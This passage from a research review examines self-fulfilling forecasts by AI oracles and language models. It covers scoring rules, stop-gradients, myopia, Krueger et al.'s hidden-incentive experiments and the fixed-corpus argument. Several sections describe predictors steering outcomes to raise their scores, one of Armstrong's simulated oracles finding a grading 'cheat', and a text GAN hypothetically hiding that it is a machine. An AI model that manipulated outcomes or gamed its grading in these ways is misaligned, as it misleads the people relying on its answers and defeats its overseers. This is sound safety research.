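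A designer could choose a rule that does favour survival. Under one strictly proper rule, for example, an accurate forecast of p scores (1 − p)². The three fixed points then score 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, and the highest-scoring forecast overall is about 2 percent, which leaves the chance of a run at about 8 percent. But somebody has to decide in advance, for every question, which answer would be good for the world, and an oracle was attractive because its designers wouldn't have to specify that.

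No strictly proper scoring rule is neutral among all fixed points. Treutlein and colleagues showed that for any fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent, either every higher fixed point or every lower one scores better.

### Changing the scoring rule

With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the public can respond to a forecast can make the error as small as desired. The equation for the error implies that the designer can do this by choosing a rule whose stake, g(p), is small compared with its growth rate, g′(p). Oesterheld and colleagues use a stake proportional to e^(Kp), which makes g(p)/g′(p) equal to 1/K everywhere. A large enough K then keeps the best forecast close to the truth for any public response within the limit.

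The drawback is that some mistakes are penalized far more heavily than others. Suppose a change in the forecast shifts the true chance of the outcome by up to half as much. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points, K must be 10, and a given mistake is then penalized about 5 times as heavily when the true chance is 67 percent as when it is 50 percent. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point, K must be 50, and the ratio rises to about 4,000. Theorem 6 of the paper shows that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

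A model trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about events near 50 percent, where the rule barely penalizes mistakes. Much smaller changes to the scoring rule also affect learning. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) compared language models trained from scratch with the logarithmic rule, the Brier score and the spherical score. All three reward honest probabilities, but the models trained with the logarithmic rule learned fastest and gave the best results, and those trained with the Brier score came last.

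The exponential rule also favours one outcome. Its score for an accurate forecast rises with p, so of the bank's three fixed points, a 90 percent chance of a run scores highest. Swapping the labels of the two outcomes would make the rule favour survival.

With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. Theorem 7 shows that for any strength of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and every scoring rule has contour lines across it along which all accurate forecasts earn the same score. The proof constructs a public that responds to a shift in the forecast along a contour by moving the true probabilities towards values where accurate forecasts score higher. The shift makes the forecast wrong, but the forecaster gains more from the new probabilities than it loses from the error. With only two outcomes, forecasts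 lie on a line, so there is no contour to move along.

This matters for language models, which choose among many thousands of possible tokens. But the proof establishes only a small unavoidable error. When the influence is weak, this error is about 0.013 times the strength of the influence, so if a tenth of each change passes through, the guaranteed error is about a tenth of a percentage point. The true minimum error may be larger.

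Chan tried adding a penalty instead. In this model, an auditor checks the forecaster and fines it if it fails the audit. The further its forecast is from the event's original probability, the more likely it is to fail. For the crowdfunding campaign, if the forecaster earns the Brier score and expects a fine of k/2 times the square of that distance, its best forecast is 60 percent plus 10/k points, or 70 percent when k is 1 and 61 percent when k is 10. No finite fine brings the forecast down to 60 percent, because the expected fine for a forecast just above 60 percent is almost nothing.

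In Chan's model, replacing the score with a flat fee makes honesty the best strategy, because the fine is then the only thing the forecaster can affect. This resembles paying an expert a salary and checking the work, but Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The scheme also assumes that the auditor can tell how far the forecast was from the truth, and an auditor who can do that may not need the forecaster. Chan also counts a forecast as honest if it matches the chance the event had before anyone announced anything. In the election example, that would be 80 percent, which becomes wrong as soon as people read it.

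Boeken and colleagues remove the part of the score that rewards predictability. A forecaster penalised only for (p − q)² has no reason to exaggerate the campaign's chances, because a forecast of 60 percent brings a penalty of zero and a forecast of 100 percent brings a penalty of 0.04. Nobody observes q, so they grade the forecast on several outcomes that occurred under it. With two outcomes, each counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, their formula amounts to subtracting p from each and multiplying the results. On average this product equals (p − q)², although it can be negative in a particular case.

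This suits questions that recur, such as the daily traffic on a road under a standing forecast, but not a bank failure that can happen only once. All accurate forecasts also have the same penalty of zero, so the forecaster would be indifferent between forecasting a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a run if both would be accurate. That removes the incentive to choose extreme forecasts, but other factors would then determine which forecast it gives.

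Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response to its forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which somebody will choose whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 and 25 percent. If the forecaster is honest, the better option is chosen and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it claims that the better option has only a 20 percent chance, the other option is chosen, so only the honest forecast of 25 percent is tested and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of distortion across all the ways people might turn forecasts into decisions. Special rules can work if the designer knows how people will decide, and Rubi Hudson has proposed making several forecasters compete.

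These results all concern a forecaster that compares forecasts by what would happen after each one. Suppose the crowdfunding forecaster instead announces 100 percent, sees that the chance is now 80 percent, and treats that chance as unaffected by its forecast. Its best forecast is then 80 percent, but announcing 80 lowers the chance to 70. Announcing 70 lowers it to 65, and the forecasts approach 60. A forecast is called performatively stable if it scores best on the outcomes it causes. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The same scoring rule can therefore lead to 100 percent or to 60 percent, depending on whether the procedure that adjusts the forecast accounts for the forecast's influence.

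## Which training methods push a predictor to use its influence?

Raising a public forecast changes its expected score in two ways. The forecast fits the true chance better or worse, and the true chance itself moves. The derivative of the score keeps these effects apart. If the forecast is p and the true chance is f(p), the expected score changes with p at the rate

g′(p) × (f(p) − p) + g(p) × f′(p).

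The symbols are the same as in the equation for the best forecast's error, with g(p) as the forecaster's stake in the event. The product on the left, the fitting term, is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high and zero at a fixed point. The product on the right, the moving term, measures what the forecaster gains by shifting the event. A training method that follows both terms moves toward the performatively optimal forecast, while one that follows only the fitting term can settle only at a fixed point.

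For the crowdfunding campaign, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the quadratic rule gives a fitting term of 4(f(p) − p) and a moving term of 2p − 1. These terms are 0 and 0.2 at a forecast of 60 percent, −0.4 and 0.6 at 80 percent, and −0.8 and 1 at 100 percent. They add up to 0.2 at every forecast, so a method that follows this sum keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 100 percent.

Supervised gradient descent, the usual way to train a predictor on known answers, follows only the fitting term. Suppose a forecast of 80 percent makes the campaign's true chance of success 70 percent. Once the campaign ends, the training program records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure and calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored against that result. A success gives an upward push of 0.8, and a failure gives a downward push of 3.2. Weighted by their chances, these average −0.4, which is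 the fitting term. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average update lowers the forecast from 80 to 79.6 percent, and repeated updates bring it towards 60. The updates ignore any effect a different forecast might have had on the result, because the calculation treats the recorded result as fixed.

Reinforcement learning on the score follows both terms. In its policy-gradient form, the program draws forecasts at random, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Forecasts of 60 percent score 0.52 on average and forecasts of 70 percent score 0.54, so training moves the forecasts upwards. This works without any information about the response function, because the score already includes the forecast's effect on the backers. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the highest, would also end at the performative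 optimum. Evolutionary selection would too, provided that each candidate is scored on the campaigns its own forecasts affected.

### Repeated retraining

In 2020 Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic developed a general theory for models whose use changes the data. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants its model considers risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. They define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that arise once people use it, and call the model with the lowest performative risk performatively optimal. If the bank's model is performatively stable, the bank could retrain it on the new defaults and get the same model.

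"Performative Prediction" studies two ways of retraining a model. Repeated risk minimisation fits the best possible model to the latest data, deploys it, collects new data and repeats. For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, each round replaces p with f(p), so the campaign forecast went from 100 percent to 80, 70 and 65. Repeated gradient descent updates the model by only one small step between rounds of data collection.

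Their example of a biased coin shows how much the two kinds of solution can differ. A visible feature makes heads more or less likely, and the forecast also shifts the odds. Suppose the feature alone would give heads a 70 percent chance, and the forecast adds a fifth of its distance from 50 percent to that chance. The stable forecast is then 75 percent, which is accurate. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time.

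Repeated risk minimisation converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth, the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches), and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, adds that even when all three conditions hold, the procedure needs infinitely many rounds to reach the stable model, so in practice developers stop when the updates become very small.

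Retraining can fail to converge when a forecast is strongly self-defeating. Suppose f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, whose only fixed point is 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent makes the true chance 38 percent, a forecast of 38 percent makes it about 64, and a forecast of 64 percent makes it about 33. The forecasts swing further from 50 percent each time. Small gradient steps would still converge here, because each one moves the forecast only slightly towards the latest outcome before the public responds again. These calculations are for a single adjustable forecast. The convergence theorems don't cover neural networks in general, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

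### Stop-gradients

Machine-learning libraries include an operation called a stop-gradient, which passes a number on unchanged but treats it as a constant when the program computes derivatives. Applying it to f(p) removes the part of the score's derivative that comes from f(p) changing with p. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, use this idea to describe both training methods and the reasoning an oracle might do internally.

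They imagine an oracle with two parts. One chooses a prediction p to maximise its score against a belief q, and the other adjusts q to match f(p), the true chance of the event after people hear the prediction. If each part takes the other's choice as given, the only equilibria are fixed points. In the campaign example, the fixed point is 60 percent, where neither part can improve its result by changing only its own number. If the predicting part moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it announces 100 percent. An oracle can therefore account for its answer's effect on the world without choosing the answer for that effect.

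Treutlein and Hudson consider the stop-gradient version safer for two reasons. Its answers are accurate, so people can base decisions on them, and it doesn't choose among fixed points by how well they score. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches, as with the newspaper's revised forecasts of a bank run. This is reassuring only if most of the fixed points an oracle might reach are harmless. Treutlein and Hudson would rather have oracles predict only things they cannot influence, and they warn that on new questions a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

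The same distinction appears in the study of regret, which measures how much better a forecaster could have done. We can calculate regret by taking the outcomes as given or by counting how a different forecast would have changed them. Suppose a forecaster always announces 60 percent for campaigns like this one. If we take the outcomes as given, its expected regret is zero because no other forecast has a better expected score. If we count influence, its expected regret is 0.08 per campaign because announcing 100 percent would have changed the outcomes and earned a better score. A forecaster who always announces 100 percent has an expected regret of 0.08 with outcomes taken as given and zero when we count influence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret with outcomes taken as given goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does.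 A developer who uses the other definition rewards influence.

### Drifting into a self-fulfilling answer

A learner can end up making self-fulfilling predictions even if nothing in its training rewards them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, gave a small model of this in the discussion under John Maxwell's post. Each round has two possible outcomes, A and B. A happens 99 percent of the time when the learner predicts it, and B happens every time the learner predicts it. The learner uses Bayes's rule to estimate how often A occurs, wrongly assuming that its predictions have no effect, and then predicts A at random with the estimated probability.

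Suppose the learner predicts A in a fraction r of the rounds. A happens in only 0.99r of them, so the outcomes keep lowering the learner's estimate of how often A happens. The estimate matches the actual frequency only when both are zero, and Kosoy concluded that the learner will eventually always predict B. This happens because each prediction of B produces slightly more evidence for itself than a prediction of A does, not because the learner compares the scores of the two answers.

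The drift in this model is very slow. A learner that gives every past round equal weight would need roughly 10³⁰ times as many rounds to halve its estimate. If predictions of A came true only half the time, it would need about four times as many. The result therefore shows the direction of the drift. Its speed depends on how unequal the two effects are and how quickly the learner discards old data.

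How the learner turns its estimate into an answer also matters. Kosoy chose random draws because they suit large outputs, such as the text of a future speech. Listing a probability for every possible speech is impractical, and the single most likely one may be quite untypical. With only two outcomes, a learner could announce the more likely one. If its estimate for A started well above 50 percent, it would announce A, see A happen 99 times in 100, and probably never switch to B.

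In Demski's example, a person tends to do what the machine predicts, which creates the same feedback. Demski added that a predictor might learn to anticipate this process and go straight to the pattern that it and the person would have settled into. Part of the convergence would then happen inside the predictor's computation, with fewer rounds of prediction and response. Demski distinguished this shortcut from a deliberate search for fixed points and expected the shortcut to be much less reliable.

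### Four oracles in a simulation

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, compared several learning methods in one artificial world. On each turn an oracle gives a number x between −5 and 5, the world produces a number y that depends partly on x, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between them. The average outcome equals the answer at two fixed points, −2 and 4. Random variation in the outcome makes the expected loss 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. The answer −2.5 is slightly wrong, since it leads to an outcome of −3, but that outcome has no random variation, so the loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also put a tiny region with zero loss around 2.5, to represent an answer that tricks people or hacks the grading.

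| Oracle | How it chooses answers | Final answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| 11 possible answers | Tries each whole number, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| 101 possible answers | Tries every tenth, then repeats the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Graded only on hidden answers | Averages past outcomes from turns when its answer was hidden | 1 | 0, leaving out random variation |

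Armstrong ran the unaware oracle 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It usually ended at 4 because an answer slightly off that fixed point produces an average outcome closer to it. The fixed point at −2 repels nearby answers, since an answer slightly below −2 produces an outcome twice as far below. Runs that fell below −2 kept falling until they hit the lower limit of −5, and without a limit they would have fallen forever. The oracle's loss was lower early in its runs than after it had converged, so learning from more data made its predictions worse, even though nothing pushed it to exploit its influence.

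The two oracles that learned by trial and error spent 1,000 turns testing their options and 9,000 repeating the one with the lowest average loss. With 11 options, the oracle could choose neither −2.5 nor 2.5, and it split almost evenly between two answers with equal expected losses. With 101 options, it found the cheat at 2.5 and gave that answer on every remaining turn. Both oracles used the same scoring and method of choice, so the larger number of options made the difference. The exact percentages depend on the curve Armstrong drew and can't be used to estimate how often a real oracle would find such an answer.

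For the last oracle, the program had a one-in-ten chance on each turn of hiding the answer and sending the world a 0 instead. The average outcome on those turns was 1, and the oracle's answers quickly approached 1. The cheat gave it no advantage because a hidden answer can't affect the outcome. But when people read an answer of 1, the average outcome is 2, so this oracle accurately predicts only what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

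### Myopia

A myopic predictor optimises only its current answer. Demski made this idea more precise by asking how much weight the predictor gives to each reward when it makes each decision. In the strictest form of myopia, it chooses its tenth answer by giving full weight to the tenth reward and none to any other.

A myopic predictor can still exploit its influence on the question it is answering now. Even a perfectly myopic reward maximiser would announce 100 percent for the crowdfunding campaign, because the campaign's success affects the score for that forecast. *Partial Agency* treated myopia and stop-gradients as the same phenomenon, but Demski later separated them for this reason. A stop-gradient removes the part of the gradient that comes from a forecast's effect on its own outcome, whereas myopia only prevents trade-offs between questions.

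Evan Hubinger concluded that myopia alone was too weak a safeguard and wanted a predictor whose objective depends on its output, but not through the output's consequences. Such a predictor could still make self-fulfilling predictions, but Hubinger was not very concerned about that as long as nothing adversarial in the model was choosing among them.

### Selection across episodes

A training algorithm can appear to grade each answer separately and still favour models that influence later ones. A commenter called Ofer described a simple case in which the algorithm checks, after each training episode, whether the model achieved that episode's goal. The algorithm leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and replaces all its weights with random ones if it failed.

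Suppose one model succeeds 99 percent of the time, so it lasts about 100 episodes on average. Another model succeeds at once and also changes the world so that it never fails again. Random replacement may take a very long time to produce the second model, but once it does, that model is never replaced. If the algorithm runs long enough, we should expect to find a model that secures its own future success, even though each check covered only the episode that had just ended.

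Another participant in these discussions suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if the policy leads to high rewards in later episodes. Ofer's algorithm clearly is, because it keeps only policies that continue to succeed. Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious mechanism for favoring such policies.

Lukas Finnveden made a related argument to Maxwell about a predictor that learns from events after it has predicted them. Finnveden imagined an algorithm that changes the predictor at random, by an amount proportional to its error. The predictor would change quickly while its predictions were bad and slowly while they were good, including when it had made them come true itself. Maxwell had been thinking of a predictor trained on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, and the two traced most of their disagreement to that difference. Finnveden also warned that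 developers who train a predictor on its own live forecasts might think they are doing supervised learning when they are doing something closer to reinforcement learning. This warning applies less to ordinary gradient updates, because even on live data they leave out the derivative's term for how the prediction changes the outcome, than to methods that try random changes and keep what works.

Ofer at first thought that evolutionary algorithms would usually also select for influence over later questions. Demski objected that they do so only if the members of the population that exert the influence benefit from it more than their competitors. Suppose some members give answers that make the next question easier, and every member then faces that question. They all score better on it, so the members that made it easier gain no advantage and lose whatever score they sacrificed to do so. Ofer agreed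 and withdrew the argument.

Dividing influence among many forecasters has a similar effect on a single question. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market that scores every trader with a proper scoring rule and publishes a weighted average of their forecasts. A trader with little weight has little effect on the event, so its score depends mostly on its accuracy. For the crowdfunding campaign, a single forecaster would choose 100 percent, while ten equally weighted traders would settle on about 61.1 percent and a hundred on about 60.1 percent.

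### Experiments on hidden incentives

Developers may unintentionally select for predictors that use their influence. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever earns the highest total score. Even if the gradient updates inside each algorithm ignore how predictions change outcomes, the search favours algorithms whose predictions change outcomes in ways that raise their score.

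Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because of bad luck.

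In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25, but it lets the learner predict the next step's first number without error. Plain gradient descent should never train the learner to do this, because the benefit comes one step too late to affect the update.

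The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect every time.

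The plain learners almost always passed both tests. Without changing the loss or the rewards, the researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often failed, especially when copying was frequent.

Part of the explanation is that the copying step can compare learners over a longer period than a single update covers. But agents failed the prisoner's dilemma test even when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was also affected by a correlation between an agent's current and past behaviour. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is benefiting from that earlier cooperation when the algorithm compares it with the others.

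They tested this explanation with Q-learning, which involved no population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, although it counted only immediate rewards. Because it seldom changed its action, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection after defection, for −0.5. It therefore failed to learn that defecting pays better from any given starting point. Failures persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in a favourable state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting.

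Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of any investment then goes to the next learner to arrive, much as in Demski's objection to Ofer. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain learners in both tests and prevented them entirely in the Q-learning runs. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

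The researchers also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Its recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, both with and without population-based training, which here copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

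With the copying, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The environment had some drift built in, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than the drift itself. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained with copying caused more drift above 60 percent accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly capable predictors could benefit from changing their audience.

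Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to this setting because the copies of the audience diverge, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. When they used it without population-based training, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well.

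## Does training on a fixed corpus remove the incentive?

In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a learner's actions on one step could change the data it received on the next. That can't happen in the offline stage of a language model's training, because people write and collect the whole corpus before the first update. Several researchers have argued that this stage therefore gives a text predictor no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. The argument is correct about what training rewards, but it doesn't fully settle how the finished model will behave.

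### The argument step by step

*Simulators* (janus, Conjecture, 2022) shows how a sentence becomes a set of training tasks. The training program makes four from "The answer is a question". It gives the model "The" and grades its prediction of "answer", then gives it "The answer" and grades its prediction of "is", and so on. The context always comes from the document, so if the model gave "answer" a 1 percent chance and "cat" a 90 percent chance, it would receive a large penalty, but the next context would still be "The answer". In practice the program handles all the positions at once, which it can do only because it already has the whole text.

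The text existed before training, so a prediction can't change the token it is scored against. It can't change any later context either, because the context at each position is the real preceding text. The response function f is therefore constant, meaning that a token's true frequency after a given context in the corpus stays the same whatever probability p the model gives it. Since log loss comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, honest probabilities have the lowest expected loss.

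With a fixed corpus, f′(p) is zero, so the moving term disappears from the derivative of the expected score. Even reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, which follow that term wherever it exists, would favour honest probabilities here, as long as the program kept taking every context from the documents.

"Honest" here means faithful to the corpus. If 30 percent of documents with a given opening go on to state a particular falsehood, the best prediction gives that falsehood a 30 percent chance. As janus puts it, training optimises GPT to be realistic rather than correct.

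A predictor trained on a fixed corpus gains nothing from a wrong guess, even one that would make later tokens easier to predict. Suppose that every document in the corpus has three tokens and 40 percent of the documents read "Ha ha ha". The others start with "We", continue with "won" or "lost", and end with "today" or "again", with all four combinations equally common. After "Ha", the rest of the document is certain, so a predictor that could choose its own documents would do best to choose "Ha ha ha".

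An honest model gives "Ha" a 40 percent chance of coming first, and a second model gives it 95 percent. If the document is "We lost again", the honest model has a loss of 0.51 on the first token and the second model has a loss of 3.00. Both models then receive the real first token, "We", and each has a loss of 0.69 on "lost" and on "again". The second model's convenient guess has raised its total loss by about 2.5 without making the later tokens easier to predict.

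The table gives the average losses. Its last two rows are for a different, hypothetical procedure. The program draws the first token from the model's own probabilities, and someone then completes the document in the usual way for that opening.

| Chance given to "Ha" | Source of the first token | Loss on first token | Loss on the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Corpus | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
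| 95% | Corpus | 1.82 | 0.83 | 2.65 |
| 40% | Model | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| 95% | Model | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The convenient guess is much worse than the alternative when the first token comes from the corpus, but much better when the model generates that token itself.

Some systems that learn to imitate data control what they are graded on. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces samples and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Janus describes a GAN for anime pictures that always draws characters in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the generator determines which pictures it is graded on, so training rewards it for leaving hands out. Janus expected that a powerful text GAN might similarly steer conversations away from topics that would expose it as a machine. A next-token predictor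 cannot avoid difficult passages this way, because the training program grades it on the passages in the corpus.

### Looking ahead is not steering

One objection is that language models do prepare for later tokens, which seems to conflict with the idea that training grades each prediction separately. Most language models are transformers, which compute lists of numbers called hidden states at each position. Computations at later positions can use these through a mechanism called attention, so the loss on the tenth token depends partly on what the network computed at the third. Training adjusts one shared set of weights to reduce the losses at all positions together, so it can favour computations at the third position that only help at the tenth.

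In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why earlier hidden states contain information that is useful for later predictions. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something that it doesn't need yet but that will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, which happens to help later too. To distinguish between these explanations, they trained some models with a stop-gradient on the hidden states from earlier positions, so that later losses couldn't shape earlier computation. These models could still leave breadcrumbs but had no training signal to pre-cache.

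The first test was an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but sometimes it has to add up the values of a rapidly varying function (the sine of ten times the number) for the previous ten numbers. Computing the function as each number arrives doesn't help with the current answer but saves a lot of work later. When the sum was required 30 percent of the time, ordinary transformers reached a scaled loss of 0.003, while myopically trained ones reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes of the ordinary models' hidden states also found stored values of the function.

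The difference was small on real text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on short passages. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 per token and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could read nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of the benefit of context. Another model, which read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but used all its own computation for the current token, had a loss of 3.26. This suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on the current token by about 0.02.

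Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before producing a token contains about later tokens. This information faded steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar. It remained high for much later tokens on a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the rest of the route, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

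None of this rewards steering the text. The gradient from the tenth token's loss measures how different computation at the third position would have changed that loss with the same ten tokens in place. It reaches the third position only through the hidden states, not through the probabilities the model outputs there, because no later position reads those probabilities during training. In the three-token corpus, a model might learn to store something at "We" that helps it choose between "today" and "again". Overstating the chance of "Ha" would still bring a penalty of about 2.5 on a document that starts with "We", without reducing the loss on later tokens.

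Conjecture's essay describes GPT's training as myopic, then qualifies this in a footnote because gradients pass through attention. The model's computation therefore helps with later predictions as well as the current one, but training does not evaluate the consequences of the text the model would write.

In 2020 John Maxwell raised a more elaborate form of the objection. Text generators sometimes use beam search, which extends several possible continuations at once and keeps the few with the highest overall probability. Maxwell argued that GPT-3 could lower its training loss by learning to do something similar internally. The example was a rhyming poem about cheeses in which "orange" looks like the most natural next word. Few words rhyme with "orange", so a model that searched through possible next lines would find many more continuations after "marigold" and raise its probability for that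 word.

But this lowers the loss only if the poet wrote "marigold". If the poem in the corpus has "orange" followed by a terrible rhyme, the search has made the prediction worse. Training here rewards the model for anticipating a writer who plans ahead, but not for making the poem easier to predict.

Commenters also doubted that such a search would help much. One pointed out that a perfect next-token predictor would already have taken every possible continuation into account. Maxwell replied that a model in training is far from perfect. Another commenter compared text to the weather, arguing that a predictor and the real author will almost certainly diverge within a few words, so searching further ahead soon yields little. A third thought a model constantly needs some anticipation, if only because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the following word. Maxwell was mainly concerned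 with what else a model might do with a general ability to search, which the training loss doesn't determine.

### Offline or online?

The same condition lay behind a disagreement between John Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden in 2019. In a post of 17 October, Maxwell argued that a predictor's model of the world might include the predictor itself, but only as one more object. Maxwell called such a predictor "dualist" because it would not connect that object with its own act of predicting. Maxwell therefore expected no search for fixed points unless somebody added one.

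Finnveden objected that training keeps whatever model scores well, whether or not it is dualist. A model that misjudged its own effect on events would make bad predictions, and training would select against it. If training produced a model that could reason correctly about its own behaviour and find fixed points, that model's predictions would come true and training would keep it. Finnveden added that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. It is unclear whether Maxwell had that case in mind.

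Maxwell described the standard setting, in which gradient descent looks for weights that minimise the loss over a set of situations paired with outcomes, and people then use those weights to make predictions. The algorithm doesn't account for hypothetical later training on later data. Maxwell also considered the case where some of the situations record the machine's own earlier predictions, including false ones. The model might learn from these that an event becomes less likely when the machine predicts it. Maxwell thought this would be of little use, because the prediction wouldn't be available to the model while it was still computing it.

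Finnveden and Maxwell traced their disagreement to the difference between offline and online learning. Finnveden then agreed that a predictor trained on pairs fixed beforehand would end up "pretty dualistic", because its predictions "obviously can't affect the data", but still expected training to favour fixed points if the loss depended on what happened after the machine made a prediction. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and was not the design the post had been about. Maxwell had also been using "gradient descent" to mean supervised learning, while Finnveden included reinforcement learning.

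Maxwell left open the possibility that a machine trained on a dataset of its own past predictions and their results might learn to make its predictions "more self-fulfilling" in order to reduce its loss on that dataset. A model could learn from such records how predictions affect outcomes. If forecasts of a bank run often preceded real runs, for example, a good predictor would learn the connection. But making a new forecast more self-fulfilling can't change an outcome that is already recorded. Training on the records would therefore give the model knowledge it could use to choose self-fulfilling answers, without rewarding it for choosing them.

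### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, had made the fixed-corpus argument in the summer of 2019, when GPT-2 was the leading text predictor. He was responding to the worry that a powerful system built to predict hidden parts of a file would manipulate or threaten people, or hack itself, to obtain files containing only zeros. Byrnes replied that gradient descent only moves a model towards the answer it should have given, a point Demski would call critical a few months later. If the model stumbled on a way to obtain easier files, later updates would be as likely to discard it as to keep it. Byrnes explicitly made this conditional on the developers fixing the training data and their order in advance.

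A predictor trained this way could still use information that nobody meant to give it. For example, if the computer takes longer to read a 1 than a 0 and the model has access to the timing, the model would learn to identify the hidden digit from the delay. Byrnes regarded this as a harmless leak that ordinary security practices could fix, since the model would be reading the answer and not changing it.

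Byrnes later became less confident in the argument after finding a way that the process of forming a prediction might make manipulative answers more likely, even without a reward for them.

*If AI is based on GPT, how to ensure its safety?*, a discussion from 2020, opens with a question about a robot controlled by a future "GPT-7" that has learned from recordings of people and other robots. When somebody asks for coffee, the model predicts that the robot will fetch it, and the robot carries out the predicted limb movements. Byrnes answered that the safety of pure predictive learning was still an open question, even for a specific transformer trained on a specific dataset. Byrnes advised the robot's makers to remove the body, keep a system that predicts text and images, and have a person review its output before anyone acts on it. This would stop the robot from wandering into unfamiliar situations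 and doing something drastic, but Byrnes did not know whether the system's answers might still become manipulative.

The robot shows how conditions that held in training can stop holding in use. While the model learns from recordings, its predictions about an arm, even wrong ones, don't change what the recorded arm does. When the model is used in the robot, its prediction moves the arm, and the camera's next picture shows the result.

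Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, clarified the argument by distinguishing prediction from "postdiction". A passenger who boards a train at 8:00 and guesses that it will arrive before 9:00 is predicting, while somebody who guesses what is printed at the back of a book is postdicting, because the answer already exists. GPT-3's training consists of postdictions, since somebody probably wrote each hidden word years earlier. The answer is "locked in" by the time the model guesses, so training gives it no incentive to manipulate the world.

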